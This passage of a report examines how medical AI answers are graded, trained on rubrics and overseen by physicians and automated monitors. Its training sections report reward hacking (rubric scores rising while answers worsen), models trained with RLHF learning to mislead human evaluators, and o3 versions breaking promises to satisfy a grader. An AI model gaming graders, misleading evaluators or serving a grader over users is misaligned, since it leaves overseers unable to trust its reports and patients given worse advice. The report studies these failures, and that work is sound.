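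The final weighing is the hardest part to split. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restarting the drug in 1,000 patients like her would prevent eight strokes and cause 30 serious bleeds over the next three months. Someone who considers a stroke four times as bad as a bleed should restart it, because eight strokes then count as much as 32 bleeds, while someone who considers a stroke three times as bad should wait. Two doctors could therefore accept every fact, calculation and guideline statement in the answer and still disagree about what to do. In practice they would also disagree about the numbers, since few trials have included patients like her.

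### Who can check which part

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits a particular person's situation and plans. A non-specialist can answer the first and often the second, but the third usually requires clinical knowledge.

Agreement among experts follows a similar pattern. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts agreed almost perfectly (0.93, where 1 is perfect) when they matched a model's references to the passages they came from, but much less (0.51) about whether statements were factual. Measures of this kind also tend to be lower when nearly all the statements are true. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether a trial had tested the relevant treatment, 0.42 on whether it had studied the relevant kind of patient, and 0.20 on whether it had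 measured the relevant outcome.

For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the answer | What a careful non-specialist can check | What still needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about her | Whether they match her record | Whether the record is out of date or lacks something important |
| Calculations | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the formula suits her, since it assumes stable kidney function |
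| Guideline statements | Whether the passage exists, is current and contains the advice | Whether it applies three weeks after a serious bleed |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers everything on a prepared list | What belongs on the list |
| The final weighing | Which outcome she fears more | How likely each outcome is for her, and what to recommend |

Software can speed up the search for the guideline passage relevant to each fact. In one test by Vladika and colleagues, GPT-4o's first choice of passage was correct 75% of the time, and its first three choices included the correct passage 92% of the time. A non-specialist who gets the wrong passage first may need to read only two more.

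The specialist's column takes less time than judging the whole answer from scratch, but it contains most of the difficult decisions. It is also where a model with more medical knowledge than generalists would most often give the right answer when the generalists are wrong. None of these studies gave non-specialists the checkable parts and a specialist the rest, then compared the result with a specialist's review of the whole answer. Such a trial would also need to measure how often the specialist had to redo the non-specialists' checks, because every repeated check reduces the time saved.

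## What happens when imperfect feedback is used for training

A grader, human or model, that marks 90% of answers correctly may be good enough to compare two finished models. Training is more demanding, because the model being trained learns to produce more of the answers that the grader wrongly accepts. The grader's error rate therefore rises during training.

### From rubric marks to a changed model

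Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs*, trained a model to answer questions about the heart. They started with Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on one workstation, and used example answers to teach it the required format. They then repeated four steps 1,000 times:

1. The model writes six answers to the same question.
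2. A model grader, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each answer meets each criterion in the question's rubric.
3. A formula turns these verdicts into one reward per answer.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average of the six. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

In the version that worked best, the reward was

$$r = 20\,s^{1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

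where *n* is the number of criteria and *s* is the share of the positive points that the answer earns, minus half the share of the negative points it incurs. The power of 1.2 slightly favours the best answers. The bracket adds up to 20% for long rubrics, where a high score is harder to get.

Six imaginary answers to the man on warfarin would get these rewards under the invented rubric:

| Answer | Reward | Position in the group |
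|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, phone call and warning signs | 22.0 | +1.6 |
| Bleeding risk and phone call (two answers) | 16.0 each | +0.6 |
| All three, but tells him to stop warfarin on his own | 9.6 | −0.6 |
| Bleeding risk only (two answers) | 7.0 each | −1.1 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the grader overlooks the advice to stop warfarin, that answer's value changes from −0.6 to +1.1, and the model becomes more likely to give dangerous advice. One such mistake has little effect, and random mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent mistake pushes the model in the same direction every time a similar question comes up.

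Training also can't add something that all six answers leave out. If none of them tells the man to ring before the first dose, they all lose the same points, so comparing them doesn't train the model to say it.

### One clinician and 56 answers

After training, the heart model scored 0.502 on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, up from 0.362. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.508 on the same questions. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly.

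A practising clinician who co-wrote the paper then reviewed 56 of the trained model's answers and judged 34 (60.7%) acceptable. The clinician rated eight (14.3%) as a serious or life-threatening risk if someone acted on them without further advice. The lower figure in the paper's abstract, fewer than 2% unsafe, counts only the one answer that the clinician labelled "unsafe". The most common problem was failing to ask for missing information (nine answers), followed by missed emergency referrals and overly broad disclaimers (five each). Only one answer contained an incorrect fact.

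This review doesn't show whether the reward tracked answer quality, mainly because the clinician didn't rate the untrained model. If the clinician would have found 60% of its answers acceptable too, training raised the score without improving the answers. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the clinician's 60.7% is higher than the automated score, but the two figures measure different things. Clinicians often disagree about such answers, so another clinician might have been much stricter.

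A better test would have several clinicians rate answers from both models without knowing which was which. It would need roughly 200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point improvement. Comparing the ratings with the rubric scores could also show whether the clinicians preferred the highest-scoring answers.

### Higher scores and worse answers

No medical study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown rubric scores rising while clinicians' ratings stayed flat or fell. Two studies found a similar pattern with models as the judges instead of clinicians.

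In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics whose points they added up. Its ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on HealthBench's separate consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote those criteria to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. The model's answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. Two model judges that saw the answers without any rubric also preferred the model's answers from before this training, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

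To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. An answer could therefore omit the most important advice, name an extra medical item and still receive a higher reward.

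The researchers then grouped the same criteria, so that a group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. If *W* is the group's weight and $p_j$ is the chance of meeting criterion *j*, improving on criterion *i* raises the expected reward at the rate

$$W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

provided the chances are independent. Suppose a model mentions the bleeding risk and the warning signs 90% of the time but the phone call only 20% of the time. If the three form a group, the rate is 0.81*W* for the phone call (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.18*W* for the warning signs (0.9 × 0.2). If the points are equal and simply added up, the model gains just as much from improving on either.

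| Training | Ordinary HealthBench score | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also fail for specified mistakes | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length wasn't the main cause. None of these versions got back to the untrained model's level on the consensus criteria, partly because points from different groups still add up. Training on example answers did better, scoring 66.3 on the consensus criteria and getting a higher ordinary score, though the model's accuracy on exam questions fell. Lyu and colleagues found no lasting gain from example answers, but that result may not hold generally.

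In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a model on medical questions once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models check the marks. On answers from before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. During training, the share of the weak grader's newly marked-as-met criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

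Ahmadi and colleagues used the same strong grader, so incorrect marks were probably not the main risk in their study. But accurate marking doesn't make up for gaps in a rubric. A doctor can list what an answer about warfarin should mention, but not every false statement it might make. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and relevance by 1.1. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for what an answer included and less than 9% for what it avoided.

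Stopping early can limit the damage. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the grader's marks kept rising. However, most of the fall on the consensus criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came within the first 50 steps.

Another option is to check the marks more closely. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that give high marks for information an answer doesn't contain, and reports that explicitly checking whether the answer contains it improved results on medical tasks.

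Doctors' corrections to training rubrics also affect the results. When Lyu and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics drafted by a language model, its HealthBench score rose from 40.6 to 46.9. With rubrics that physicians had corrected, it rose to 51.0. Training with rubrics built from 119 general principles that the team drew from the corrected rubrics gave a similar score of 51.1, so developers may be able to reuse a limited amount of doctors' work on many new questions. But models graded the answers, and the ordinary HealthBench score can rise while answers get worse on the consensus criteria. On a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained with corrected rubrics scored slightly lower than the one trained with the drafts (81.7 against 85.3).

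### A trained model that clinicians preferred

Training on rubrics can also produce answers that clinicians like better. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations, with another model playing the patient. Some patients withheld important facts. In one case, a woman with swollen lips mentioned only "a blood pressure pill" unless the model asked for its name. The pill was lisinopril, which had caused the swelling.

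The grader saw the whole case, including the diagnosis, so it could check the model's diagnosis without working out its own. The main reward had a maximum of three points, five-ninths of which were for diagnosis and management. A critical failure could lose the model up to three points, enough to cancel everything else it had earned.

Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and untrained models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and its management plans in 75.3%. In simulations with difficult or misleading patients, diagnostic accuracy as measured by the grader rose from 81% to 88%, and missed warning signs fell by 31%.

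This is the best evidence among these studies that training on rubrics can improve medical performance as clinicians judge it. The study didn't separately vary the known diagnosis, the heavy penalties and the stronger starting model, so it's hard to know which made the difference. A language model wrote the cases and their diagnoses, so training can teach the model to ask better questions and use the knowledge it already has, but it probably can't teach medical knowledge that the case-writing model lacked.

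### Learning to please raters and graders

Clinicians' preferences are less reassuring if training also makes mistakes harder for them to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect in small models of the time. In one experiment, they trained a model to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, using scores from a reward model fitted to people's judgements. New evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Their approval rate was 6 percentage points higher after the model was trained, although its accuracy barely improved. They accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41.0% before training.

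The same happened with programming. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked programs, and evaluators had ten minutes for each program. The rate at which they accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points after training. Although Wen and colleagues hadn't trained either model to mislead anyone, the question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

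The evaluators were not doctors and the models are now old, so we can't use these figures to predict how much the problem affects medical training. But the effect only requires raters to miss some errors and the model to be able to learn which ones. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study also worked quickly, spending about five minutes per question. A medical version of the experiment could use cases with confirmed diagnoses and measure how many wrong answers doctors accept before and after the model is trained.

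A model can also learn to aim at the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

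| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the later version kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favor the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers.

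A medical model with this tendency might answer carefully whenever it expected to be graded against a rubric, and rubric tests couldn't reveal how it would answer when it didn't expect that. Højmark and colleagues didn't test medical questions, and released models also go through safety training. Their results are a reason to check medical chatbots for the tendency, but they don't show that these chatbots have it.

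### Weak critics and debate as sources of reward

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, and researchers hope the stronger one will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weaker model the easier job of commenting on the stronger model's answer, perhaps by pointing out a missing condition. The stronger model then revised its answer. Jin and colleagues kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the stronger model to answer without comments as it would have with them.

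On 121 graduate-level science questions, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training but fell back to 39.3% by the end, so the evidence that the method improves scientific reasoning is weak. On a test of following instructions, its accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, and the gain lasted.

Jin and colleagues also tested comments without using them for training. Comments from a critic that scored 40% on competition mathematics problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems out of 60. They didn't test whether the stronger model would have improved as much by revising without comments. On another science test, the most misleading comments removed the benefit.

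A generalist who can't judge the whole answer about warfarin might still be useful as this kind of critic, since they can point out that the model never asked about the man's last blood test. But Jin and colleagues needed known answers to filter out bad comments, so the method suits cases with confirmed diagnoses better than open-ended advice.

Debate could supply the reward more directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy using macro F1, the measure also used to check HealthBench's grader.

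| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

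In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. During training, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. In the other two pairings, the critics were no better than the judges at recognising correct answers, and the judges checked less once a critic had given an opinion. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

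Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first message, so one critique per answer may be enough. But the researchers measured only label quality and didn't train a model on the labels. A model trained this way might learn to write answers whose faults the critic misses, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with human evaluators.

Neither the weak-critic experiments nor the debate experiments included medical advice. Both relied on tasks with answers that researchers could verify.

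## Evidence from supervised consultations, deployed systems and known diagnoses

Once a medical model is in use, its developer can see what patients ask. But patients ask far more questions than doctors can read, and there are no prepared answers to compare the model's answers with. The developer can have doctors check a small share of the model's answers, or look for cases where a later test confirmed the diagnosis.

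### How much of the traffic physicians can read

Physicians had reviewed about 700,000 responses for OpenAI by June 2026, a tiny share of ChatGPT's health traffic. If the "billions" of health messages ChatGPT receives each week means two billion, the reviews equal about 0.035% of one week's messages, or three and a half minutes of traffic. OpenAI says a physician reviews a new response every few minutes. At one review every three minutes, nearly 600,000 messages arrive between reviews.

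Doctors can't realistically read every message. At one minute each, reading two billion messages would take more than 800,000 doctors a 40-hour week.

A developer can learn a lot from a tiny fraction of a model's responses, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many responses are in it and hardly at all on how many the model gives in total. If 2% of responses contain a serious mistake and reliable doctors read 10,000 random ones, their estimate will usually fall between 1.7% and 2.3%, whether the model answered two million questions that week or two billion.

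Rare failures are much harder to find this way. A mistake in one of every 100,000 responses would occur 20,000 times a week, but a sample of 10,000 would miss it 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, doctors would have to read about 300,000 random responses, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. OpenAI's total is larger, but the company describes the responses as examples that reflect real use, which isn't the same as a random sample.

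More reviews don't correct the reviewers' own mistakes either. Suppose 1% of responses contain an error, and the doctors notice 70% of those errors but also object to 3% of the sound responses. Even with a very large sample, they would report an error rate of about 3.7% instead of 1%, and about four in five of their objections would be wrong.

### What a 71% fall in flagged problems means

An automated monitor can check answers that no doctor will see. OpenAI uses monitors to look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health responses. In June 2026 it reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The company had released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May, so a better model may explain the drop.

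OpenAI's announcement gives no starting rate, though. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. With two billion responses a week, the lower rate would leave 58 million flagged answers a week in the first case and 580,000 in the second.

Real errors may have fallen by less than 71%. Suppose 5% of responses contained an error the monitor could recognise and 2% contained one it couldn't. If only the recognisable errors fell by 71%, the total would drop by about half, from 7% to 3.5%, and the monitor would miss more than half of the remaining errors. This could easily happen if the monitor and the model learned from the same text.

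Real errors may also have fallen by more than the share of responses flagged. For example, if the monitor initially flagged 10% of responses, including 2 percentage points of false alarms, and the false alarm rate stayed the same, then real errors fell by 89%.

A monitor that checks for false statements will miss much of what clinicians object to. For example, the clinician who reviewed Ahmadi and colleagues' heart model rejected 22 answers but found an incorrect fact in only one of them.

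To find out how good a monitor is, a developer could ask specialists to review some of the responses it flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. The unflagged responses take the most work. If one in 500 contains an error, specialists would find only about ten errors in 5,000 reviews. But a developer who skips these reviews learns only about errors the monitor already catches. Monitors can therefore replace much of the routine reading, but someone who can recognise the errors still has to measure what the monitors miss.

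### Services where clinicians review the conversations

Some medical chatbots have few enough users for clinicians to follow every conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations and assigns each remaining conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. K Health's chatbot interviews patients, and a licensed clinician then reads the transcript and handles the patient's care.

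ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, needs much less of clinicians' time because it passes a question to nurse-midwives only when it can't answer. The nurse-midwives then vote on a reply. This works if the model detects which questions it can't answer correctly, because a confident wrong answer would never reach the nurse-midwives.

Vedadi and colleagues at Google wanted a physician to approve all advice without having to be available during the conversation. Their system, g-AMIE, works in three steps:

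1. The model interviews the patient by text. A separate component checks each reply and rewrites it if it contains advice about that patient's diagnosis or treatment.
2. The model writes a note with the patient's history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician later reads the note and the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

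### What reviewers added to g-AMIE's work

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of documents. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed and edited the documents without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the documents before and after these edits, which makes it possible to separate the model's work from what the reviewers added.

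| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, according to a model grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

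The independent physicians rated the combined work of interviewer and reviewer good in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% and 43.3% for the two groups of clinicians. Starting from the model's notes led to better results in this setting.

The reviewers thought about 40% of all sections, from the model and the clinicians alike, needed a clinically significant edit. In g-AMIE's notes, the plan needed such edits most often (50%). Reviewers added urgent tests, moved patients to a higher level of care, shortened long passages and corrected invented or missing details. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the note with the transcript, even with less medical knowledge than the model. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such details.

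Yet the edits didn't improve the model's diagnoses overall. The independent physicians judged that editing made g-AMIE's list of diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so the result suggests that editing did harm, but not strongly. It fits what happened when dermatology doctors reviewed CORA's answers.

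The 13 apparent losses have other possible explanations. Reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to shorten the notes, and raters may have marked the notes down for lacking them. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that reviewers and raters had different readers in mind, because a note that suits the next doctor may not suit the patient or the billing department. Some of the losses may therefore reflect disagreement about what a note is for.

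Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. At that rate, one doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. This gain would be valuable to a clinic but is far too small to cover a chatbot with billions of messages a week. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on the clinicians', probably because the model wrote more.

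Another weakness of the arrangement is that a reviewer sees only what the interview brought out. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%), and Vedadi and colleagues note that even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them. But the note may look complete even if nobody asked an important question. Several reviewers said afterwards that they wanted to contact the patient directly.

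The comparison with clinicians is probably unfair because doctors don't usually interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and the participants had no training for it. The comparison of notes before and after editing doesn't have this problem, so it is more useful for oversight.

### Microsoft's system on cases with known diagnoses

Other physicians judged whether the edits to g-AMIE's notes were improvements, so that result depends on their opinions. When a patient has a confirmed diagnosis, researchers can instead score the model and the doctors against it.

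*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals each finding only on request. If a requested test isn't in the file, this model makes up a result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none gave away the diagnosis.

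Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to tests that cost too much. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

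However, most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. On its own, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases, compared with 81.9% when it simulated the panel without a budget and 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel. The panel reduced costs more clearly than it improved accuracy.

The doctors in the 2025 comparison were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because the cases are online and a search might have found the answers. They were right in 19.9% of cases overall, and the best doctor was right in 41%.

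This rule took away tools that doctors use every day. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, with a fairer comparison and a second set of 325 cases from an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 22% on the complex cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the more exact figures:

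| Cases | Generalist physicians | MAI-DxO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases, doctors with references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47.1 points |
| Emergency department cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | 33.5 points |

Access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap on the complex cases, so the ban on them explains only a small part of the system's lead. The choice of generalists may explain more. The journal's cases come from across medicine, and a hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist. As EconoTimes notes, Microsoft didn't compare its system with teams of specialists. The results show that the system diagnoses such cases far better than a generalist working alone, but not that it outperforms every doctor who could check it.

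A grader still has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same disease. In the 2025 study, o3 did this using a rubric that physicians wrote. Its marks agreed with physicians' marks with a kappa of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Two physicians marking HealthBench answers agreed with a kappa of only about 0.36. Matching a diagnosis to a known answer is much easier than judging advice, and a generalist can do it for a disease they would never have thought of.

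MAI-DxO could have done well because its models had memorized published cases. To test this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the others, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

A more serious limitation is that none of the patients in the journal's cases were healthy. If a disease affects one in 1,000 people who complain of tiredness, a system that always detects it but also flags it in 2% of the others would raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 people, of which 20 would be false. A test that included only seriously ill people would not reveal these false alarms. Collections of solved cases also leave out patients whose doctors never found the cause.

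Real emergency patients provide a more natural test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Microsoft plans to go further with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. To know which was right when the two differ, the researchers would need to follow the patients until a test or the course of the illness shows the correct diagnosis.

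### When there is no test for the right treatment

A correct diagnosis often leaves the treatment open. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job and that doctors are still better at weighing treatments. Even when an X-ray has confirmed that someone has pneumonia, no scan can confirm that they should have stayed at home rather than gone into hospital.

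On written cases, though, the study that included the emergency patients found that OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on questions about managing patients, while physicians scored 34%. The answers were graded against a rubric, so the scores measure agreement with the experts who wrote it. Researchers have to track patients' outcomes to find out whether following the model's advice is better for them.

The best-known attempt is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits. The model checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes, whereas usually clinicians check the model. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence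 of benefit therefore again comes from physicians' ratings, and the patients' outcomes are inconclusive.

### Why outcomes make slow and noisy feedback

The lack of a clear result at Penda isn't surprising, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If 4% of patients are still ill a week later and better advice would lower this to 3.6%, a trial needs about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial needs about 350,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a drop in a serious harm from 10 to 8 in every 10,000 patients.

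Trials that assign whole clinics to work with or without a model need even more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The formula for how much a panel of similar raters is worth also applies here. With 500 patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.01 between their outcomes, a trial needs six times as many patients as one that assigns patients individually.

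A popular chatbot has enough users for such a trial, but its developer seldom learns what happened to them. Users who recover have no reason to report it, and the developer can't hear from those who die. The outcomes it does learn about are therefore a poor guide to the rest.

Even complete records could mislead a developer, because sicker people get different advice. If 1,000 people asked about chest pain, the model might send the 100 who seemed most at risk to hospital and tell the other 900 to see their doctor that week. If five people in the first group died despite treatment and one in the second group died, the death rates would be 5% and 0.1%. A developer who rewarded advice according to survival would then teach the model not to send people to hospital, even if hospital treatment had saved dozens of lives. Adjusting for how ill people were would help, but the chatbot receives only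 what they typed.

Assigning the advice at random would solve this problem. Doctors can't ethically randomize advice they believe is dangerous, but they can randomize between two options when competent doctors disagree about which is better. Ratings are also least useful to a developer on questions where doctors disagree, so a trial would be most useful there.

Patient outcomes also arrive too late to guide much of a model's development. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. By the time a trial had followed patients for a year, the developer would probably have replaced the tested model several times. The result might still apply to the newer models, but someone would have to show that their advice was similar or better.

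Even a large trial often can't show which treatment is best for a particular patient. For the 81-year-old woman deciding whether to restart apixaban, a trial could replace the invented numbers of strokes and bleeds with real ones, though it would be hard to find enough patients like her. It still couldn't determine how much worse a stroke would be for her than a bleed.

Some medical advice has a consequence that doctors can measure within days. The man who takes metronidazole with warfarin can have a blood test that shows how slowly his blood clots. A trial using this test could show whether it is better to cut the warfarin dose in advance or keep it and test early, without asking any doctor to rate the answers. If 70% of patients stay in the safe range with one plan and 60% with the other, a trial with about 350 patients in each group would probably detect the difference. But a patient in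 the safe range can still bleed, and the blood test doesn't show whether the model told him which signs of bleeding to look out for.
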